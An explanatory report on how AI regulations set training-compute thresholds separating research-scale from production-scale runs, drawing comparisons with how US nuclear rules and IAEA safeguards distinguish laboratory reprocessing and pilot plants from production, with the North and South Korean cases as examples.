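# Compute Thresholds That Separate Research-Scale from Production-Scale AI Training

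## What a compute threshold is, and why a rule may need several

A compute threshold is a number in a law or agreement on artificial intelligence. When the computation used to develop a model exceeds that number, the developer's legal duties change. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, had one at 10²⁶. Some proposed international agreements have more than one threshold, with the lowest far below these. All of them are based on the observation that most AI training is small and a little of it is enormous, and that regulators have reason to care mainly about the enormous part.

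### Operations, speed and training

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP can also refer to the total number of steps. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s. It can do 312 trillion operations a second, so running it at full speed for a week comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The number 10²⁰ is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the total by ten.

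A rule can limit total FLOP, which applies to a training run, or FLOP/s, which applies to a cluster of chips, whatever runs on it. A cluster's FLOP/s determines how long it needs to reach a given total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has drafted an example treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the numbers in it. The treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and monitoring starts at clusters of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at full rated speed the whole time would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that most training on a closely related chip runs at 15 to 35 per cent of rated speed. Even at 35 per cent, the 16 H100s would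 need nearly six years.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by exposing the model to data. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Developers begin with pre-training on a large, varied set of text or images, which gives the model its general knowledge. They then refine the model in post-training, using methods such as fine-tuning on narrower examples and reinforcement learning on graded answers.

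Whether a rule should count both stages is less settled than it was. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 per cent, excluding one small robotics model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened as developers got more out of other techniques, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

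### A ladder of run sizes

Cost follows from the same quantities. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars this way:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Dividing a run's total FLOP by the chip's peak FLOP/s, the utilisation rate and 3,600 (the seconds in an hour) gives the number of chip-hours. With a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. The costs in the table below are scaled from this range.

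Two recent runs suggest that the low end of the formula's range is closer to the actual cost for a well-organised developer. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built with partners including Imperial College London. It puts the cost of the final run, which used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, at under $450,000, compared with about $550,000 at the formula's low end. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 run cost $490 million, compared with a low end of about $600 million. The Grok estimate relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch calls vague.

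Nearly every compute figure in the table is an outsider's estimate. For example, DeepSeek says that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, has 49 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on a little over 32 trillion tokens (word fragments). The table's figure comes from simple arithmetic on those two numbers.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rough cost of the run | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
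| 10²⁰ | $100–600 | One A100 for a week, 1.9 × 10²⁰ | Heim and Koessler |
| 10²¹ | $1,000–6,000 | Five A100s for a week | Same arithmetic |
| 10²² | $10,000–60,000 | Early GPT-3-family models that could do some arithmetic, 2 × 10²² | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |
| 10²³ | $100,000–600,000 | Thomson, 4.6 × 10²³, leaving out the pre-training of the model it builds on | Chen and colleagues |
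| 10²⁴ | $1–6 million | DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about 5 × 10²⁴ | MIRI |
| 10²⁵ | $10–60 million | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 10²⁵; GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek; Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ | $100–600 million | Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁷ | $1–6 billion | Possibly the largest models of 2026 | Informal guesses |

Compute estimates for the largest models are the least reliable. Observers who put Anthropic's Mythos at around 10²⁷ FLOP start from how many chips the company probably had and for how long, and guess the rest. Estimates for smaller models are better but still imprecise. When a developer publishes too little to calculate from, Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's test scores, and it found that this method misses the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a survey from about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵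 FLOP and another 22 that it believed were below that level but could not confidently rule out. That leaves many models in doubt for a legal threshold, at least for anyone without access to the developers' records.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. Training costs have grown more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because each dollar buys more computation every year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the cost trend and projects that single frontier runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The growth in compute may not continue at this rate, though. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

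### Why compute at all

Regulators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, though most would rather set thresholds on capabilities directly. MIRI points out that nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent a dangerous model. Erben and colleagues give four reasons for choosing compute as the proxy.

Training compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's error in predicting unseen text falls as training compute rises. Skill at real tasks also improves with compute, but less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that scores then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The smooth fall in prediction error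 would not have warned a regulator of that jump.

Developers can also estimate compute closely enough to be useful before they start, because a run that uses thousands of chips for months has to be planned. Outsiders can partly check the figure, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, even if it never sees the model or the data. Finally, compute rises with cost, so a duty that begins at 10²⁶ FLOP falls on organisations that can spend $100 million or more on one run. A student with one chip for a week uses less than a hundred-thousandth of that compute.

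However, better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Heim and Koessler accept this and conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They would base most decisions about safety measures on what that closer look finds.

### Three things "research" can mean

Drafters who want to exempt research from a rule have to define it, and "research" has three meanings that are easily confused. It can mean work done by a university or public institute rather than a company, work meant to learn something rather than make a product, or work done on a small scale. These categories overlap less neatly in AI training than in many other fields, where the small projects are also the academic and exploratory ones and a rule can work without distinguishing them.

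Companies do a great deal of research, if research is defined by its purpose. Denain and Wu compared what three developers spent on computing for research and development with what they spent on final training runs, meaning the runs that produce a released model. The final runs came to 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments at various scales, on generating artificial training data, and on models the companies never released. OpenAI's total was about $5 billion, of which roughly $4.5 billion went on work other than final runs. These are shares of spending, and the split in operations is probably less lopsided because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Still, a blanket exemption for runs whose purpose is to learn could cover most of the computing that the biggest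 commercial developers do.

Experiments are also part of developing the product. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who says that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large run. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its total compute, including experiments, was probably larger. GPT-5 would therefore have counted as the smaller training effort under a threshold based only on the final run.

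Thomson is hard to classify for a different reason. A company built it with a university among its partners, for commercial use in legal, tax and journalistic work, but the team also published its methods as a blueprint for other institutions. Chen and colleagues say their training budget is usually reserved for smaller-scale ablation studies, which remove one ingredient of a method to see what it contributed. So the 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP run that produced Thomson's finished model would be a routine test for another developer. A well-funded university group could also afford a run of this size, especially if it started, as Thomson's developers did, from a model that somebody else had pre-trained and released.

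A regulator also needs different evidence for each meaning. Who is doing the work is a matter of public record, although a partnership can put a university's name on a company's project. Purpose is harder to establish, because the chips do the same arithmetic whatever the motive, and a model trained out of curiosity can go on sale the next day with no further training. Size is the only one of the three that a regulator can measure from the hardware, which is a large part of its appeal. MIRI's draft relies mainly on size but allows for exceptions by purpose, naming safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

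### What a tier can do

A tier is the range of run sizes between two thresholds. A rule can exempt the runs in a tier, require notice of them, require approval before they start, or forbid them. Notice informs the regulator of a run but gives it no power to stop the run.

The consequences of a mistake differ widely among these four treatments. Unnecessary notice gives a developer some extra paperwork. Unnecessary approval delays the developer by weeks and takes up the time of regulatory staff qualified to judge applications. An unnecessary ban deprives people of the model and whatever good it would have done. A drafter can therefore require notice at a low compute threshold, even though most runs there are harmless, but will want a stronger case before banning runs at that level.

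One number cannot serve all of these ends, because it sorts runs into only two groups. Take a rule with a single line at 10²⁴ FLOP and a ban above it:

- A run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP needs neither notice nor permission.
- A run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.

Under a rule with a single threshold that bans training above it, no one ever has to file a report or wait for approval. If the rule requires notice instead of banning those runs, the regulator learns about every large run but can't stop any of them. A rule that leaves some runs unrestricted, requires notice for others, requires approval for larger ones, and bans the largest needs three thresholds. Two are enough if notice and approval start at the same size, as in MIRI's design, which leaves training unrestricted below 10²² FLOP, requires declaration and advance approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibits training above that. Koopmanschap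 and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find a similar pair of thresholds when they compare proposals for international agreements, a "regulated" one where licensing or monitoring starts and a "strict" one where prohibition starts.

Under MIRI's thresholds, a new run the size of DeepSeek-R1's or gpt-oss-120b's would be illegal, although people could keep using existing models. Thomson's final run was more than four times MIRI's post-training limit, so it would also be illegal if all of it counted as post-training. A developer starting from scratch could apply for permission to use the same 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

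One threshold is arguably enough if crossing it only starts a review and the regulator then decides from tests of the model itself. Erben and colleagues make this argument about the EU's threshold, which they would raise to 10²⁶ FLOP and use to find the ten or twenty most advanced models, so that the authorities could examine those properly. MIRI wants several thresholds because it fears that the examination would come too late. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a regulator can safely wait for a model to exist before deciding what to do about it. A rule that requires approval for training, or forbids it, has to apply before there is a model to test, when the planned size of the run is one of the few facts about the future model that anyone can check.

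## Choosing what the line measures: how nuclear rules define laboratory reprocessing

A rule that regulates research less strictly than production can distinguish the two by the purpose of the work, the quantity of material or computation, or the type of facility. Nuclear law has examples of each. Chemists can study reprocessing on a laboratory bench, while a large plant can use the same process to supply plutonium for weapons, and governments have spent decades writing definitions to separate the two. Most of those definitions combine these criteria, sometimes within a single clause.

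### What reprocessing is

While uranium fuel is in a reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium and some splits into intensely radioactive fragments called fission products. Reprocessing is the chemical separation of the plutonium and leftover uranium from those fragments. In the most common method, Purex, operators chop up the used fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and use a solvent to extract the uranium and plutonium. Both can be reused in reactor fuel, but the plutonium can also be used in a bomb, and it is much easier to handle once the fission products are gone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, estimates in its safeguards glossary that a well-prepared state would need one to three months to make the metal parts of a weapon from plutonium in used fuel, one to three weeks from separated plutonium compounds, and seven to ten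 days from plutonium metal. The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, as the approximate amount at which the possibility of a bomb cannot be excluded.

### The American definition, clause by clause

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses what it calls production facilities. The definition is in the eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, and it takes in three kinds of facility:

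- reactors designed or used mainly to make plutonium or uranium-233;
- facilities designed or used to separate the isotopes of plutonium;
- facilities designed or used to process irradiated material that contains "special nuclear material", meaning plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium.

Reprocessing comes under the clause on irradiated material. That clause sets no minimum facility size, so a single small room counts as a production facility unless it fits one of three exceptions. It also matters little who runs the room, because the NRC's definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies and public or private institutions, with no special exemption for universities.

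The most important exception for research covers "laboratory scale facilities designed or used for experimental or analytical purposes". A facility must qualify on both size and purpose, so the exception excludes a large experimental plant and a small plant that produces plutonium for sale. The NRC sets no numerical limit for laboratory scale and doesn't define "experimental" or "analytical", so an operator near the boundary can't determine by measurement whether a facility qualifies.

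The NRC defines "research and development" in the same section, broadly enough to include demonstration work and the experimental production of materials, but it didn't use that phrase in the exception. If it had, the owner of a demonstration plant could reasonably have argued that the plant needed no production licence.

The NRC exempts laboratories that separate plutonium isotopes if they are for experimental or analytical purposes *only*. Its similar exception for reprocessing laboratories omits the word "only". On a literal reading, a reprocessing laboratory could take on some other work and keep its exemption, while a plutonium-isotope laboratory could not. The section has no explanation for the difference, which may be a drafting accident. A laboratory built for experiments could also arguably satisfy the words "designed or used" by its design alone, whatever its operators did there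 later.

The NRC does set numerical limits in its exception for very dilute material. The exception applies where the only special nuclear material in the irradiated material is enriched uranium and the plutonium that irradiation produced in it. For each gram of uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that enrichment usually concentrates, the material can contain at most 10⁻⁶ grams of plutonium and 0.25 millicuries of radioactivity from fission products, or about nine million atomic decays a second.

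Both limits are ratios, so an operator can process any total amount. But the limit on plutonium relative to U-235 makes plutonium impractical to accumulate, however large the plant is. At the maximum concentration, a tonne of U-235 comes with one gram of plutonium, so collecting 8 kg of plutonium would mean processing 8,000 tonnes of U-235. The ratio does not restrict the uranium, which might itself be enriched enough for a bomb, but the uranium was just as suitable before it went into the reactor.

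The exception for small batches depends on purpose, quantity and licensing. The operator must already hold a licence to possess and use the irradiated material, under other parts of the NRC's regulations or a state's equivalent. That licence must authorise processing in batches to separate selected fission products, and it must limit each batch to 100 grams of enriched uranium and 15 grams of any other special nuclear material. The 100-gram limit applies to the total weight of the enriched uranium, not just the U-235 in it. An operator who qualifies is still supervised, but under a different licence from the one a production facility needs.

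The definition limits the size of a batch but not the number of batches. Someone who kept 15 grams of plutonium from each batch would have more than 8 kg after 534 batches. The licence is supposed to prevent this, since it authorises separating fission products but not stockpiling plutonium. But removing fission products from irradiated material involves some of the same chemistry as recovering plutonium, so inspecting the equipment might not be enough, and a regulator would have to check what the operator kept.

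### The same exception for enrichment

Enrichment, the other main route to bomb material, raises the share of U-235 in uranium. In the eCFR's *§ 150.3 Definitions*, the NRC defines a uranium enrichment facility as any facility for separating uranium isotopes or enriching uranium in U-235, except laboratory-scale facilities for experimental or analytical purposes only. Like the exception for reprocessing, this one gives no number, but it adds the word "only".

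However, the definition also covers any equipment or device capable of separating uranium isotopes, and any important component designed for it. This part has no laboratory exception. Read literally, the definition could exempt a working centrifuge in a university laboratory as a facility but still cover it as a device. The NRC presumably did not intend this, and any definition that lists both sites and equipment could easily repeat the mistake.

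Section 150.3 also defines a production facility more generally, as equipment that the NRC has determined by rule to be capable of producing special nuclear material in a quantity significant to "the common defense and security", or in a manner that affects public health and safety. This definition is close to what legislators worry about, but operators can't apply it until the NRC has made that determination, so the more detailed clauses are needed.

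### Facilities and other locations under IAEA safeguards

The IAEA's job, unlike the NRC's, is to detect whether a state diverts nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It does this through accounting and inspection, known as safeguards. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons accept safeguards on terms that follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, a model text usually cited as INFCIRC/153. The agreements apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, although the full procedures start only after mining and ore processing. Ten grams of plutonium in a university laboratory therefore start out under the same agreement as ten tonnes in a plant.

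INFCIRC/153 names seven types of installation as facilities, including reactors, isotope separation plants and reprocessing plants. Any other location is a facility if people there customarily use more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. This threshold therefore applies to a laboratory that only uses plutonium, but not to a reprocessing plant, which is a facility whatever its size.

Places below that quantity are called "locations outside facilities" in the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text, INFCIRC/540, dates from 1997. The definitions are almost identical from state to state. A recent example is Overheid.nl's *Aanvullend Protocol bij de Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (2025), which the Netherlands signed for its Caribbean territories.

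A state must give the IAEA design information on every facility, including its purpose, nominal capacity and layout. It must send preliminary information on a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA can therefore learn of a reprocessing plant before it contains any plutonium to weigh.

The IAEA glossary defines a reprocessing plant by its equipment, as any plant specially designed for reprocessing or containing essential equipment capable of it. A plant that has never run would therefore count. The glossary makes an exception for analytical instruments in its definition of enrichment plants but has no such exception for reprocessing.

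The definition still depends on the word "plant", and neither document specifies when a few shielded boxes and some glassware count as one. The Additional Protocol refers to locations outside facilities where people have carried out activities related to reprocessing, so it evidently treats some of this work as happening outside plants. Because "plant" is undefined, scale again affects what the definition covers, and disputes over particular laboratories tend to start with that word.

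### Effective kilograms and the exemption for small amounts

The effective kilogram adjusts the weight of nuclear material by type. For plutonium it is simply the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

At 20 per cent enrichment, 100 kg of uranium comes to 100 × 0.2² = 4 effective kilograms. At 5 per cent, the same weight comes to 0.25. Natural uranium counts at one ten-thousandth of its weight, and thorium and uranium at 0.5 per cent enrichment or less count at half that rate.

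The IAEA must also exempt small amounts from safeguards if a state asks, as long as the country's exempted total stays under a ceiling. Plutonium and enriched uranium share a ceiling of one kilogram, calculated with a different weighting. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment. Below 20 per cent, it counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. The table applies these formulas to some common materials and adds the significant quantity for each.

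| Material | One effective kilogram | Most that a state can exempt | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 1 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90 per cent | 1.2 kg | 1.1 kg | 28 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 5 per cent | 400 kg | 80 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Uranium depleted to 0.5 per cent or less | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

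A state can exempt only an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium, but a full significant quantity of natural uranium. Natural uranium must be enriched, or irradiated in a reactor and then reprocessed, before it can be used in a bomb. The IAEA estimates that this would take three to twelve months, which gives inspectors more time to detect a diversion.

One effective kilogram determines whether a location is a facility, and the exemption ceiling limits how much material a state can exempt from safeguards. The significant quantity is the amount whose diversion inspectors aim to detect, and they use it for planning. It has no such legal effect on the holder, so a state with 7 kg of plutonium has to account for it just as a state with 9 kg does.

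If someone processes or stores exempted material together with safeguarded material, the IAEA has to reapply safeguards to it. States with an Additional Protocol must also report the quantity, use and location of material exempted under the ceiling. INFCIRC/153 has a few separate exemptions based on use, such as the one for gram quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium in instrument sensors.

### Research that uses no nuclear material

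A limit in kilograms doesn't cover work that involves no nuclear material. A team could design a reprocessing plant, or test its pumps and solvents with harmless substitutes, without using any plutonium. This gap was part of a larger problem with safeguards. According to the IAEA, its efforts to strengthen them in the 1990s followed the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states that already had comprehensive agreements. Those efforts led to the 1997 model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare some research whether or not it involves nuclear material.

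The protocol's declaration requirements depend on the subject of the research and the state's connection to it. A state has to declare research on process or system development in seven areas of the fuel cycle, including enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, if it funds, specifically authorises or controls the work, or if someone does it on the state's behalf. For private research with no such connection, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to supply information, and only about enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain radioactive wastes.

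The protocol excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, along with research on medical and agricultural applications, industrial uses of radioisotopes, health and environmental effects, and better maintenance. It covers a university that develops a reprocessing method with a government grant, but probably not a company studying the basic chemistry of plutonium solutions. It does not specify where basic chemistry ends and process development starts, and a research group can easily do both in the same year.

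The vagueness matters less because the duty is light. The protocol text on Overheid.nl requires a general description of the work and its location within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, with updates by 15 May each year. The IAEA can request clarification and seek access to a research site to resolve a question or inconsistency, normally with at least 24 hours' notice, but it may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

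The wording depends partly on whether a state has nuclear weapons. The European Union's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999) has the same clause on state-backed research that involves no nuclear material. The version published by the UK Government (2018) is narrower because the UK is a nuclear-weapon state. It requires declarations only of research done for, with, or otherwise relevant to a state without nuclear weapons.

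Inspectors can also learn from equipment about work before nuclear material arrives. The Additional Protocol requires states to describe the scale of operations at places that carry out certain industrial activities, including building hot cells. These are shielded chambers where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. The protocol covers a cell, or a set of interconnected cells, with a total volume of at least 6 cubic metres and shielding equivalent to half a metre of dense concrete. Because interconnected cells count together, a builder can't avoid the limit by dividing one large chamber into several small connected ones.

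### Controls on exporting the technology

Export controls put more weight on who is receiving the technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of governments, 46 of them in 2011, that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. Its guidelines are not a treaty, and members apply them through national law. The 2011 revision, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), tells suppliers not to authorise transfers of enrichment or reprocessing facilities, equipment or technology unless the recipient meets at least these criteria:

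- It belongs to the non-proliferation treaty and fully complies with it.
- It is not in serious, unresolved breach of its safeguards obligations, and the IAEA is able to carry out its safeguards agreement there.
- It follows the group's guidelines and has reported effective export controls to the UN Security Council.
- It has an agreement with the supplier on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and any later transfer to someone else.
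- It has promised to meet agreed standards of physical protection.
- It has committed to IAEA safety standards and accepts the international safety conventions.

The recipient also needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, or a regional accounting system that the IAEA's board has approved as an interim arrangement. Even then, suppliers should encourage it to accept a plant with supplier or multinational participation instead of a purely national one. The criteria have no exception for small reprocessing plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group generally updates its guidelines every year, so anyone borrowing the wording should check the current text.

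The 2011 guidelines do recognise a stage between research and production, but for new enrichment technology. Participants can develop such a technology together, but stricter conditions on transfers must apply before they deploy a prototype. A prototype is a system or facility operated to gather technical information on whether the process could work on a large scale. Calling this work research does not exempt an operator from the controls, because the drafters drew the line at the learning that comes just before production.

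### What each kind of line does well and badly

Purpose is usually what legislators care about, but it is also the easiest of the three to claim. A nuclear facility's purpose can also change later, as a trained model's can. The draft text of the UK Government's *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) therefore requires operators to declare preliminary plans as soon as they decide on a design change that alters a facility's purpose, type, category of material, design capacity or maximum inventory. They must then submit a final design at least 200 days before the conversion starts. This helps with honest operators who change their plans, but does less about those who never meant to keep to the original purpose.

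A rule can rely more safely on a laboratory's stated purpose when the owner has little to gain by misstating it. An owner has a strong reason to claim a purpose that exempts the laboratory from licensing. Under the Additional Protocol's research declarations, the stated purpose only puts the laboratory on a list, so an owner tempted to describe process development as basic science would gain less by doing so. A drafter could also require more than a statement, as the NRC does in its batch exception. That exception ties the purpose to a licence and a weight limit, so a false claim would leave some evidence.

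Quantity is easier to check because inspectors can weigh material and take samples, but the results are not fully objective. Some plutonium always sticks to pipes, filters and tanks, where it is hard to measure, and the IAEA has to judge whether a gap in the accounts is larger than measurement error would explain. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. A batch with 16 grams of plutonium is hardly more dangerous than one with 15, and no physical fact makes one kilogram the right amount to exempt.

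The more serious weakness is that people can stay under a quantity limit by splitting the material into smaller amounts. The IAEA uses the term "protracted diversion" for taking many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. A limit on each batch does little by itself to prevent this. For exemptions, INFCIRC/153 avoids the problem by capping the total exempted in a country at any one time. For international transfers, it requires notice when shipments between the same two states total more than one effective kilogram over three months, even if each shipment is smaller. A quantity threshold therefore needs to specify which amounts to add together and over what period.

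When rules classify by type of facility, a regulator can identify a reprocessing plant from its design and start asking questions before construction, rather than waiting until there is separated plutonium to weigh. It is also harder to disguise equipment for cutting up and dissolving used fuel than to misdescribe a research programme. But classifying by type ignores scale. Under the UK's draft regulations, no reprocessing facility can qualify as a facility "with limited operation", however little material it handles. This may be sensible caution for an installation that can produce bomb material, but it gives small operators a strong reason to argue that they run a laboratory, not a plant.

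A drafter can soften a type-based rule by adding a capacity limit. The Additional Protocol's export entry for reactors excludes those designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. An explanatory note says the exclusion is not meant for reactors that someone could reasonably modify to produce significantly more, or for those designed to run for long periods at significant power. The note brings back some judgement about what is reasonable, but it lets the rule exempt small research reactors without also exempting a larger one running at low power. The protocol's export entry for reprocessing plants has no equivalent minimum.

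## Deciding how to treat pilot-scale work: cases from nuclear and chemical control

Engineers usually build a pilot plant between the laboratory stage and the full-sized plant, to run the whole process at a smaller scale. A rule that exempts laboratories and licenses production plants has to classify pilot plants as one or the other, or give them their own tier. Nuclear agreements have mostly treated them as the beginning of production, while the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them a separate tier with numerical limits.

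### Why regulators single out the pilot plant

A chemist can show that the chemistry works by separating a gram of plutonium in a shielded box, but that won't teach her whether the pumps will clog or how to stop plutonium from collecting in one tank until it starts a chain reaction. Engineers learn these things in a pilot plant. The people who run it can later run the larger one, so expansion after that mostly takes money and construction.

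A reprocessing pilot plant can also produce a dangerous amount of plutonium by itself. The largest plants are designed to process 1,000 tonnes of used fuel a year (Podvig 2016, *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty*). Used fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1 per cent plutonium, so 1,000 tonnes contain roughly 10 tonnes of plutonium, or 1,250 significant quantities. A plant a thousandth of that size could still separate about 10 kg a year, more than one significant quantity.

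Small plants are at least easier to check. Thomas Shea, then an IAEA official, explains in *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* that the agency's goals are fixed at the amount needed for one weapon, so inspections have to become more intrusive as throughput grows. If inspectors can measure plutonium to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 100 grams in a plant that handles 10 kg a year, but 100 kg in one that handles 10 tonnes, enough to hide the loss of a dozen bombs' worth. A pilot plant therefore produces enough plutonium to be dangerous, but little enough that inspectors with good accounts can still detect a diversion.

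A limit on each batch slows accumulation but doesn't prevent it. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 15-gram exception, a laboratory would need 534 batches to reach a significant quantity, which would take more than ten years at one batch a week or about two years at one every working day. Ten laboratories working at the faster pace could do it in eleven weeks. The delay is valuable if inspectors visit regularly and compare what went into the laboratory with what is left.

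### North Korea's "Radiochemical Laboratory"

North Korea joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until April 1992. The following month it gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material, which listed a building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Officials said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a nearby reactor, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994). The Federation of American Scientists gives about 90 grams and dates the work to 1989. Even the larger amount is an eightieth of a significant quantity.

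The building was much larger than the declared output would suggest. Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, visited in May 1992 and reported that it was about 80 per cent complete, with about 40 per cent of its equipment installed. He said he had "no doubt" that the IAEA would have considered it a reprocessing plant if it were completed. Albright also reports that North Korean scientists had first separated plutonium in 1975, in gram quantities, at another laboratory. By the time inspectors arrived, the country had separated about 100 grams and built most of a plant.

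The inspectors' samples soon contradicted the declaration. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates how long ago someone purified the plutonium. Albright says samples from the plant's glove boxes indicated that North Korea had purified plutonium on separate occasions in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also differed from the mix in the declared product, which suggested that the operators had processed additional fuel. North Korea replied that the waste had mixed with waste from 1975. Some US and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box measurements.

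Inspectors could show that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but not by how much. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says that the agency could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". The extra material would have been a few tens of grams at most if it came from a small research reactor, but could have been several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor. Albright estimated that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

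The IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused, saying they were military. On 1 April 1993 the agency's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it, found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. Inspectors monitored a freeze on the plant from 1994 to 2002, but the plant is still in use under its old name. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said it was active between January and September 2025, processing fuel from the reactor, according to *UAEA* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah.

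A drafter who relied on this building's declared output or its name would have classed it as a laboratory. Its design capacity was the better guide, and inspectors could see most of that on their first visit.

### South Korea's unreported experiments

South Korea's case involved far less material. On 23 August 2004 its government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the experiments produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, at an average of 10.2 per cent U-235 and a maximum of 77 per cent. At the average enrichment, that is about 20 milligrams of U-235. Shea gives 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as adequate for a first weapon.

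The plutonium work began earlier, in 1981, when scientists irradiated a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium in a research reactor in Seoul. They dissolved it in April and May 1982 and tried to separate the plutonium with a version of the Purex process. South Korea said the assembly had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, and expected that less than 40 milligrams of this was in the resulting solution. Forty milligrams is 1/200,000 of a significant quantity. South Korea said the scientists had done the experiment purely out of scientific interest.

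The IAEA found the first evidence in November 1997, when swabs from the reactor's shielded cells contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The technique was new, and the agency treated the result cautiously. The IAEA raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation until March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the finding. South Korea also refused visits to the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and maintained until August 2004 that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.

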